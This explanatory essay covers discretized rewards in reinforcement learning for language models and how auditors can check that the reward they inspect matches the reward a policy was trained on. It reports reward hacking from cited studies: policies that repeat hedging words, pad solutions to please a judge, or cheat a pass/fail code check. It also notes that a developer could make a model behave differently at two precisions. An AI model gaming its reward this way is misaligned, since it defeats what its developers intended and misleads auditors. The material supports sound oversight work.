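The slope comes from a different function than the output, so the method can move a threshold the wrong way and produce a worse reward. But the loss is always computed on the hard reward, so there is no later hardening step that could create a gap. Kim's logic gate networks that used one gate per node were trained this way and had no gap at the end, and Marton and colleagues use the same technique to train hard tree policies directly. Neither Kalra and Brown nor Bewley's group used it to fit a reward.

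### Scores that separate equally good answers

So far the case for training on a hard reward has been that people can read it. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that a hard reward can also produce better policies, because continuous reward models give different scores to equally good answers, which they call oversensitivity.

Standard benchmarks can miss the problem entirely. Write the score as

$$r(x,y) = s\,u(x,y) + d + \eta(x,y), \qquad |\eta(x,y)| < s/2,$$

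where $u$ is the answer's true quality as a whole number, $s$ and $d$ set the scale, and $\eta$ is an error. With $s = 1$ and $d = 0$, bad answers ($u = 0$) score between −0.5 and 0.5, and good answers ($u = 1$) score between 0.5 and 1.5. Every good answer beats every bad one, so the reward model gets a perfect result on any benchmark that pairs a good answer with a bad one. Yet two good answers can differ by almost a full point. If the errors are spread evenly over their range, the scores of two equally good answers differ by more than 0.2 in $(1-0.2)^2$, or 64%, of pairs. A pass mark at 0.5 removes all of these differences and still puts every good answer above every bad one.

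The error may depend on something a policy can learn, such as tone, so training won't necessarily average it out.

The pass mark works perfectly here only because the errors are never large enough to make the scores of good and bad answers overlap. Viswanathan and colleagues also analyse normally distributed errors. By their formulas, if the standard deviation of the error is half the distance between good and bad answers, the raw reward ranks a good answer above a bad one 92% of the time and below it 8% of the time. With a pass mark halfway between them, the good answer ranks higher 71% of the time and lower 2.5% of the time, and the two tie otherwise. Discretizing therefore turns most of the wrong rankings and many of the right ones into ties.

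### Clusters instead of a fixed scale

In practice nobody knows where the pass mark should go, and it may differ between prompts. The method that Viswanathan and colleagues propose groups the scores of the responses to each prompt. It estimates how uncertain each score is by running the reward model four times with dropout, which randomly switches off a small share of the network's internal values (2% here). If two responses differ by $m$ and their scores have standard deviations $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, the probability that the true difference is smaller than a tolerance $\Delta$ is

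$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta - m}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta - m}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right).$$

The algorithm merges the most similar responses first, and every pair in a cluster must have a probability above some minimum. It then ranks the clusters by average score and uses each cluster's rank as the reward for its responses.

For the Skywork reward models, the tolerance was 10 and the minimum probability was 80%. Suppose three responses score 12, 5 and −1.5, each with a standard deviation of 2. The probability that two rewards differ by no more than 10 is 86% for 12 and 5, 89% for 5 and −1.5, and 11% for 12 and −1.5. The algorithm merges 5 with −1.5, and 12 can't join them because it is too far from −1.5. The response that scored 12 therefore gets a higher reward than the one that scored 5. Without the third response, those two would have been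 in one cluster and received the same reward.

A response's reward depends on which other responses the policy produced, so an auditor has no fixed reward function to inspect before training. The auditor can study the raw reward model and the clustering rule, or read the logged ranks after training.

Clustering can also reverse a ranking, which rounding on one fixed scale can't do. If responses scoring 5 and 1 have very little uncertainty, they form a cluster with an average of 3. A response that scores 3.5 with a standard deviation of 12 is too uncertain to join them, so it ranks above the cluster and gets more reward than the response that scored 5. Uncertainties estimated from four runs are rough, so such reversals are possible, though Viswanathan and colleagues don't report how often they occur.

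They tested the clusters on questions from RewardBench 2 that have several right answers. The table shows how often a right answer beat a wrong one and how often two equally good answers tied. A difference in reward counted only if it exceeded a tenth of the normalized scale.

| Reward model | Right beats wrong, raw | Right beats wrong, clustered | Equal answers tie, raw | Equal answers tie, clustered |
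|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

For the two Skywork models, clustering still separated almost half of the pairs of equally good answers. The benchmark's accuracy measure, which requires every right answer to score higher than every wrong one, fell from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1 and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM. The clustered rewards are much worse by this measure, so the argument for using them depends on how well the policies trained on them perform.

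### What the policies learned

In one experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a harmless-looking bias into a reward model. Most of its training pairs rewarded following instructions correctly, but 10% or 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly" over confident language in answers that were equally correct. The researchers then trained policies on the raw scores and on the clusters.

With the 20% mixture, the policy trained on raw scores hedged more and followed instructions less well as training continued. Its answer to one riddle was a casino, and it eventually repeated "possibly" throughout the reply. The policy trained on clusters learned to hedge a little but kept most of its ability to follow instructions. Capping the most extreme scores worked well with the 10% mixture but failed badly with the 20% mixture.

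An audit of the raw scores would not have covered a policy trained on the clustered ranks, or vice versa. Where clustering gives a hedged answer the same rank as a plain one, an auditor who read only the ranks would expect no extra hedging, and would be wrong about a policy trained on the raw scores, which favor the hedged answer. An auditor who read only the raw scores would expect more hedging than training on the ranks produced.

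They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 ordinary prompts, using the four reward models in the table and two strengths of KL penalty. They tested each policy on three benchmarks, which gives 24 comparisons between raw and clustered rewards. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons and was not significantly worse in any of the other 14.

With only three runs per setting, one standard deviation is a lenient threshold, so even a large loss can count as "no significant loss." With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, the average score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 51.6% on raw rewards to 33.4% on clusters, where the standard deviation was 28.3. Two runs near 50% and one near 1% would give those cluster figures. One run had collapsed because the policy answered the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question. Policies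 trained on raw rewards sometimes failed in the same way.

Some of the gains came from limiting the damage done by training. The untrained model scored 47.2% on MATH. With the stronger penalty, training on ArmoRM's raw scores reduced this to 20.8% on average, while training on the clustered scores gave 45.1%. For Skywork V1, whose raw scores already worked well for training, the raw version gave 51.9% and the clustered version 52.6%. Clustering seems to help most when the raw reward is easy to exploit, which is also when the two policies differ most and auditing the wrong version would be most misleading.

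Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, found a similar benefit from a simpler kind of discretization. They trained a chatbot for emotional conversation, using a reward model that estimates the probability that a response is better than a fixed reference answer. Training the policy on a binary reward for beating the reference gave better results than training on the probability itself. It also delayed reward hacking, which in this project usually meant ever longer responses. A likely reason is that the binary reward stays the same when a response that already beats the reference improves from a probability of 0.6 to 0.9.

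This evidence is thin because Zhang and colleagues show the comparison only as training curves. But their binary reward is easier to audit than the clusters. It depends only on the conversation, the response and the reference answer, so an auditor can calculate it for any response before training starts.

### What ties cost

Discrete rewards produce ties, and under GRPO a group in which every response ties provides no learning signal. Suppose a policy writes eight solutions to a problem, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. If each solution has a 50% chance of being correct, all eight get the same reward less than 1% of the time. This rises to 43% of the time when each solution has a 90% chance of being correct, and 66% when each has a 95% chance.

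In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with a discretized reward. The share of responses with an advantage of zero rose from about 40% to 69%. Accuracy on OlympiadBench peaked at 46.3% and then fell to 43.0%.

In the first experiment, a judge that graded each solution's reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1 replaced the correctness check. The policy learned to write very long solutions that the judge scored highly, and accuracy dropped from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps as the reward approached its maximum. The policy trained on the same three-level score that an auditor would see, so having few levels does not by itself prevent reward hacking.

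The method keeps the correctness check and uses the judge only to compare correct solutions with one another. It normalizes the two scores separately and adds the resulting advantages. The share of zero advantages stayed near 44%, and accuracy reached 51.3%. The judge's grade matched the majority grade from three people for 94.6% of 332 correct solutions, which means that many of the quality differences the binary reward had hidden were real.

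### Adding noise to break ties

*ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) breaks ties by adding random noise to the discrete rewards. The simplest version adds a number between −0.05 and 0.05 to each reward before group normalization. With this noise, GRPO needed about 1,000 steps to reach the accuracy it otherwise reached after 9,000. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, final accuracy on MATH rose from 48.0% to 52.0%, and it was 52.6% with bell-curve noise.

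Wei and colleagues suggest that the random updates in tied groups may help the policy explore and escape flat regions, where it would otherwise get no signal. That can't be the whole explanation, because noise a fifth as large helped much less, even though normalization should scale noise of either size to the same magnitude in a tied group. Noise ten times as large risked hiding the real reward.

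Tan and colleagues found that randomness can also hurt the policy, which did worse when they replaced the judge's grades for correct solutions with random ones than it did with the plain binary reward. The amount of noise may explain the different results. In a group with four correct and four incorrect solutions, the uniform noise in *ReDit* typically shifts an advantage by about 0.06. The random grades were normalized separately, so they shifted the advantages of correct solutions by about 1, as much as correctness did.

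This kind of noise is fairly harmless for an auditor. The policy no longer trains on exactly the displayed reward, but the difference has no pattern the policy could learn.

### When discretizing helps and when it hurts

Discretizing helped Viswanathan's group, while adding noise to discrete rewards helped Wei's group. These results are compatible because the two groups started with different rewards. A learned reward model gives almost every response a different score, and some of those differences are errors that a policy can exploit. Discretizing merges scores, which removes some of these errors. An exact check of a mathematical answer has few errors to remove, but it stops distinguishing between responses once most of them are right. Wei's group also added noise to the continuous scores of a learned reward model, which made no noticeable difference to speed or accuracy.

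The two aims conflict when a developer coarsens a learned reward so much that most groups tie. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that discretizing could slow learning and lower the best performance a policy reaches. Whether it does depends on what the differences between the merged scores reflected. In the hedging experiment, equally correct answers differed in score because of a bad habit, so merging their scores helped. In the mathematics experiment, the score differences between correct solutions reflected better reasoning, and using them raised accuracy by 5 points. A developer can't tell which case applies from the number of ties alone.

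Developers who train on a hard reward therefore have a reason to add something that breaks ties, and an auditor should ask what they added. When every solution in a group is correct, the method in *PAPO* updates the policy using only the judge's grades. A display that listed only right and wrong answers would show no reward difference within those groups, even though the policy was still learning from them.

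## Measuring the gap in an audit, and the conclusions it affects

Training on the displayed reward removes the gap, but many auditors will face a system whose developer trained on a different reward. They can measure the gap if they can score the same responses with both rewards, or have the developer do it. Measurements that need less compute miss more. Counting flips takes a few hundred scores, while training a second policy can take as much compute as the original run.

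### Flips in a sample of pairs

Take $n$ pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Write $r$ for the optimized reward and $d$ for the displayed one. The flip rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\big(r(y_i)-r(y_i')\big)\big(d(y_i)-d(y_i')\big)<0\Big].$$

The product of the two reward differences is negative when the rewards disagree about which response is better. It is zero when either reward ties the pair, so the auditor should count displayed ties separately. A display with five levels could reverse no pairs and still tie half of them.

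If the true flip rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no flips in $n$ independent pairs is $(1-p)^n$. With 300 pairs, that chance drops below 5% once $p$ passes 0.99%, so an auditor who finds no flips in 300 random pairs can be 95% confident that the flip rate is at most about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs with no flips. If the auditor finds three flips in 300 pairs, the upper bound is about 2.6%.

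This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. Sixty-four responses to one prompt make 2,016 pairs, but if the copy scores one of those responses wrongly, many of the pairs flip together. The auditor can take one pair from each prompt or resample whole problems, as Shewale and colleagues did for their confidence intervals.

For quantized reward models, a few hundred pairs give a usable estimate of the flip rate. In Shewale and colleagues' counting test, raising the sample from 200 problems to 500 lowered the average error from about 1 percentage point to 0.73. The auditor should record the margins as well as the number of flips, because a raw flip rate carries over poorly to other kinds of data.

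The flip rate also gives some indication of how often users will see a different output. Across six combinations of reward model and quantizer, it had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how often best-of-64 returned a different solution. The change in benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the same outcome, but six cases are too few to show reliably that the two correlations differ.

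A plain count treats all flips alike, although some affect training far more than others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, worked out how much for GRPO with a cheap pass-or-fail check that a policy can cheat. If $k$ of the $K$ responses in a group pass, each passing response has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}.$$

In a group of 16, a response that passes by cheating has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one to pass, and 0.25 if 15 pass. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems, and 24% of its responses cheated at the start. They could run a stricter check on only some of the responses. Checking the groups with the fewest passes first brought cheating close to zero within about ten steps, while checking groups in random order left it between 36% and 52%.

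Before each run, they also added up the advantages of the cheating responses, accounting for the planned checks. The sign of that total correctly predicted whether training would suppress cheating in 33 of 39 runs, but its size didn't predict which way of allocating the budget would work best.

An auditor can similarly weight a disagreement between two rewards by the response's share of the group's total absolute advantage. In the earlier group with optimized rewards of 1, 2 and 6, no pair flipped, but the displayed rewards gave the middle response an advantage of the wrong sign. The distances from the optimized mean are −2, −1 and 3, so that response carries one sixth of the total. Calculating this share requires whole groups from the training logs instead of separate pairs.

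### Differences hidden within one level

When a display has few levels, most of its errors are ties, and the flip rate misses them. The auditor can instead ask how much of the optimized reward's variance lies among responses that share a displayed score. For one prompt $x$, the hidden share is

$$H(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid x, d)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(r \mid x)}.$$

Suppose two responses fail, with optimized rewards of 1 and 3, and two pass, with rewards of 5 and 7. The total variance is 5 and the variance within each level is 1, so the pass/fail display hides 20% of the variance. On a second prompt, both responses pass, with rewards of 5 and 7, so the display hides all of the variance.

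How to combine the prompts depends on the training algorithm. Adding up the variances across prompts gives 2 out of 6, or 33%. GRPO scales the rewards in every group to the same spread, so the average of the two prompts' shares, 60%, better describes how much of its training signal the auditor can't see.

The calculation requires no more than scoring each response twice. The auditor can also check whether anything predicts the variation in score that the labels hide. If length explains much of the variation among responses labeled "not judgmental", a policy can learn to exploit length. If no feature the auditor tests explains the variation, it may be closer to noise, although a policy may find a pattern that the auditor didn't test.

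The hidden share can't replace the flip rate, because a display that reversed its levels, scoring every good response 0 and every bad one 1, would have the same hidden share as the correct version. It is also nearly useless for quantized copies. They give most responses different scores, and a level that contains only one response has no variance within it.

### Distances that ignore harmless changes

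Flip rates and hidden shares apply to finished responses. When a policy acts over many steps, two rewards can differ at every step and still favour the same behaviour. Potential shaping, for example, adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A robot might earn a bonus for approaching a door and lose the corresponding amount for backing away. The terms cancel along a path, so shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

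Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, built the EPIC distance to ignore such changes. EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first replaces each reward $R$ with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are random states and actions. Adding shaping to $R$ leaves this expression unchanged. The distance is then $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two transformed rewards over a sample of transitions. It runs from 0 to 1, and a correlation of 0.99 gives 0.07. The calculation needs no training, and a rough version for a set of simple rewards took 17 seconds.

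Gleave and colleagues suggested that an auditor could interpret one reward model and get some guarantees about others close to it. Their guarantee limits the loss from following one reward's best policy when the other reward counts:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}.$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the reward, and $K$ is set so that neither best policy makes any transition more than $K$ times as often as it appears in the sample. With a typical size of 0.5, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the ideal case of $K = 1$, the bound is 800 times the distance. If rewards run from 0 to 1, returns can reach 100, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 requires a distance of at most 0.0125, or a correlation of at least 0.9997. Few discretized copies will pass that test, so EPIC is more useful for comparing several copies than for certifying one.

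EPIC also scores rewards on combinations of states that may never follow one another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this takes learned rewards outside their training data, where they are inaccurate, and proposes a distance that uses the environment's actual transitions instead.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, prove that EPIC can be small even when the loss is large relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. Their own family of distances avoids this. One version transforms each reward into

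$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return that some fixed policy $\pi$ gets from state $s$. It then divides the result by its overall size and measures how far apart the two rewards are. In environments with finitely many states and actions, the distance is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies in the same order. It gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst possible loss. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this version had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

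When a language model gives a single response, no state follows it, so $V^\pi$ is the average score of the policy's responses to that prompt, and the transformation simply subtracts that average. Skipping this step can badly mislead an auditor, because only differences within a prompt affect which response the policy learns to give. Suppose that, under both rewards, the variance of average scores between prompts is 100 and the variance of scores within a prompt is 1. If the two rewards agree perfectly on the averages but are unrelated within prompts, their overall correlation is 100/101, or 0.99. After the auditor subtracts each prompt's average, the correlation is 0.

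Distances between rewards can be greatly overestimated when they are calculated from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped version of itself. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. For the exact opposite reward, the estimate was 1.71. They attribute the overestimate to noise, which can only add to the distance. An auditor should therefore compare the optimized reward with a shaped version of itself in the same way, and use the result as the baseline for zero distance.

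These distances are unaffected by scale by design, but scale still affects the policy when the reward includes a KL penalty. The auditor should therefore report both the distance and the ratio of the two rewards' spreads.

### Training a policy on each reward

The strongest test trains one policy on the optimized reward and another on the displayed one, then scores both under both. Write $J$ and $\hat J$ for average returns under the optimized and displayed rewards, and $\pi$ and $\hat\pi$ for the policies trained on them. The two losses are

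$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat J(\hat\pi) - \hat J(\pi).$$

The vehicle from the soft-tree example, with $\beta = 20$, shows how to read them. Assume that a policy trained on the hard reward settles at 0.55, in the middle of the ideal band.

| Policy | Soft reward per step | Hard reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on soft, speed 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Trained on hard, speed 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

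The losses are 0.10 under the soft reward and 0.20 under the hard one. Kalra and Brown trained both kinds of policy but scored them only on the true reward, and neither loss can be calculated from those scores.

The developer has already trained one of the two policies, but training the other once is rarely enough, because two runs on the same reward can produce different policies. The auditor needs enough runs to distinguish the effect of the different rewards from this variation. Ten seeds per reward were too few in Kalra and Brown's Atari experiments.

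Two rewards can also differ meaningfully when losses are small. Gleave and colleagues give a gridworld in which two rewards have the same best path but an EPIC distance of 0.27. If the floor becomes slippery, a detour around a cliff is worthwhile under one of them. Training can also fail for reasons unrelated to the reward, in which case a poor policy is weak evidence about the reward.

An auditor can also measure the gap without a second policy, which takes less compute. Arunkumar and colleagues scored every response with the exact reward while the model trained on a flawed verifier, so they could see at which step the average exact reward and the average verifier reward separated. An auditor can do the same afterwards from saved responses. Averages can still mislead. When the model that had learned to pad its explanations was later tested on real access policies it had never seen, it got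 the highest combined score of all the models tested, although its precision tied for the lowest. Citing almost everything happened to raise the combined score on those policies.

### Whose outputs to score

All of these measurements depend on which responses or states the auditor samples, and training changes what the policy produces. As a policy improves, its responses cluster at the top of the scale. The margins between them shrink, so flips become more common. More responses also share the highest displayed level, which raises the hidden share. A distance computed on the starting policy's behaviour may give almost no weight to states that the trained policy visits often. Cross-evaluation uses trained policies, but the final policy may no longer show behaviour that a difference in reward produced earlier in training.

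Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the danger with a maze reward called "Mirage". It was identical to the true reward except near a distant spot, where it was higher than at the goal. They measured its EPIC distance from the true reward on three samples and compared it with a reward learned from preferences.

| Reward | Random policy | Expert policy | Mixture of both | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
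| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Policies trained on the true reward scored −5.2. On the random policy's states, Mirage looked four times closer to the true reward than a reward that trained good policies. On the expert's states it looked almost perfect, because an expert at the true task never goes near the distant spot. Mirage's error was visible only on states from the mixture, which got around the wall and then wandered.

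A policy trained on Mirage would have gone to the spot by itself, so scoring the policy's own behaviour is the most direct way to find a difference that training has exploited. A sensible sample includes behaviour from the starting policy, several checkpoints and the final policy. Reporting the results for each separately keeps a large harmless portion from diluting a small harmful one.

### Which conclusions survive

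A measured gap doesn't invalidate a whole audit. It threatens some conclusions much more than others.

| Conclusion from the displayed reward | When it also holds for the optimized reward | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| "This feature is not used" | Both rewards share the parts the auditor read | The optimized reward moves when only that feature changes |
| "This category outranks that one" | The average lead is larger than any error tied to the category | A new sample in which the optimized averages have the opposite order |
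| "The reward has this maximum" | Only approximately, and only with a limit on the largest error | An input with a clearly higher optimized reward |
| "The policy will seek these states" | Rarely, from the reward alone | Logged behaviour in which the trained policy goes elsewhere |
| "This reward cannot be exploited" | Never, without a proof about the optimized reward itself | One bad response with a high optimized reward |

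The claim about features held for the CartPole tree because its soft and hard versions use the same gates. It is less reliable for a quantized copy, because rounding can turn a small weight into zero, as it did with the weight of 0.04 in the earlier example. The copy then ignores a feature the original uses. Later steps can also add a dependence on a feature, so if the developer subtracts a length penalty, the optimized reward depends on length even if the reward model does not.

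Claims about categories of responses are more reliable than claims about individual pairs. Suppose quantization adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.6 to each score, and the auditor compares 400 polite refusals with 400 rude ones. The errors shift the difference between the averages by only about 0.04, so an average lead of 0.5 is safe even if many individual pairs change order. But errors that depend on the category don't average out. If the copy scores all long responses too low, and polite refusals are longer, a larger sample won't remove the bias.

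For the maximum, suppose the two rewards never differ by more than $\epsilon$. Let $\hat x$ be the best input under the displayed reward and $x^*$ the best under the optimized one. Then

$$r(\hat x) \ge d(\hat x) - \epsilon \ge d(x^*) - \epsilon \ge r(x^*) - 2\epsilon.$$

The input with the highest displayed reward therefore has an optimized reward within $2\epsilon$ of the maximum, but it can be completely different from the input that reaches that maximum. The quantized reward models, for example, picked a different one of 64 solutions for a third of the problems. An auditor who needs to find the second input should search with the optimized reward, starting from the first.

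Predictions about what a policy will seek can fail even with a perfect copy of the reward model. In the ordinary CartPole task, the cart didn't run off the track, though someone reading the tree might have expected it to. What a policy does depends on where it starts, what it tries during training and how the developer processes the reward. The logs are better evidence of what it does than the reward is.

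Finding no exploits in the discretized copy is weak evidence that the original reward model has none, particularly since quantization made some reward models harder to exploit. If an auditor does find a bad response that the copy scores highly, scoring that response once with the original is enough to show whether the original has the same fault.

### Tying the copy to the training run

Every comparison so far assumes that the auditor has the reward function used in training. The most direct way to check this is to recompute rewards that the developer logged during training. The auditor, not the developer, should choose which rewards to recompute, and should compare the raw scores first, then the rewards after rescaling and penalties, and finally the advantages. If a mismatch first appears at a later stage, it points to the missing step.

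Auditors often can't expect the correct version to reproduce logged scores exactly, because hardware and batching can change the last digit. Scores from the wrong version usually differ by more. For the Llama model under NF4, the noise that Shewale and colleagues measured in the margins suggests an error of about 0.6 per score if errors in different responses are independent. That is several times the spacing between neighbouring BF16 scores, so a few dozen logged scores should be enough to tell which of the two versions produced them.

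As with the 300 pairs, if 300 randomly chosen rewards all match, auditors can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the log came from a different function. But if the developer briefly used another reward model, for 0.5% of training, a random sample of 300 would contain none of those rewards 22% of the time. Sampling from every interval between checkpoints protects better against this than sampling from the log as a whole.

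To make the check possible, the developer has to keep more than the scores:

- a cryptographic hash of the reward model's weights, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any weight does, with the dates on which each version was in use
- the precision of both the stored weights and the calculations, and the software and hardware that ran them
- the hardening rule, such as top leaf or branch by branch for a tree, and mode, mean or sampled grade for a judge, along with the judge's prompt and scale
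- the post-processing, including normalization constants, clipping limits, penalties and any noise added to break ties
- complete groups of responses, with the probabilities that the policy and the starting model gave them, since nobody can recompute an advantage or a KL penalty from a single response

A judge that samples its grades won't return the same grade every time, so the auditor has to rely on the logged grades and check that new calls produce a similar distribution.

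A developer can also deliberately make copies of a model behave differently at two precisions. An auditor who has reason to distrust the developer should therefore test the version that ran in training, at the precision it used. Matching scores show that the function reproduces the log, but the log itself could be falsified. The auditor could repeat one update from a saved checkpoint with the same data and check whether the policy's parameters change as the developer recorded.

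### What audit laws require

Illinois has the first US law requiring large AI developers to undergo independent audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Similar laws in California and New York do not require these audits. The Illinois audit requirement covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). It starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

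The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act's requirements for a safety framework, which each large developer must write, publish and follow. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the framework's subjects as assessment and mitigation of catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and risks from internal use of models. That summary doesn't mention reward models. Developers must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes items in this report such as supported languages, intended uses and summaries of risk assessments, all of which concern the finished model and not the reward used to train it.

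The access rule is broader. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it requires the developer to give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary to complete the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but allows the developer to impose security and confidentiality protocols. Those protocols needn't prevent the measurements described here. The developer could keep the weights on its own machines and let the auditor work on them there, choosing the pairs, watching the scoring and recomputing logged rewards.

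Other governments are considering audits too. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license organizations to audit large developers. It also describes a Virginia law, SB 384, that directs state officials to study the idea. As DLA Piper presents them, both address who should perform audits but don't specify which parts of a training system auditors would examine.

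Whether an Illinois auditor can see a reward model will probably depend on what the developer promises in its framework. If the developer lists inspection of reward models as a safeguard, the auditor has good grounds to ask for the weights, the logged rewards and the post-processing code, because checking compliance would be difficult without them. Otherwise, the developer can argue that the audit doesn't require those materials.
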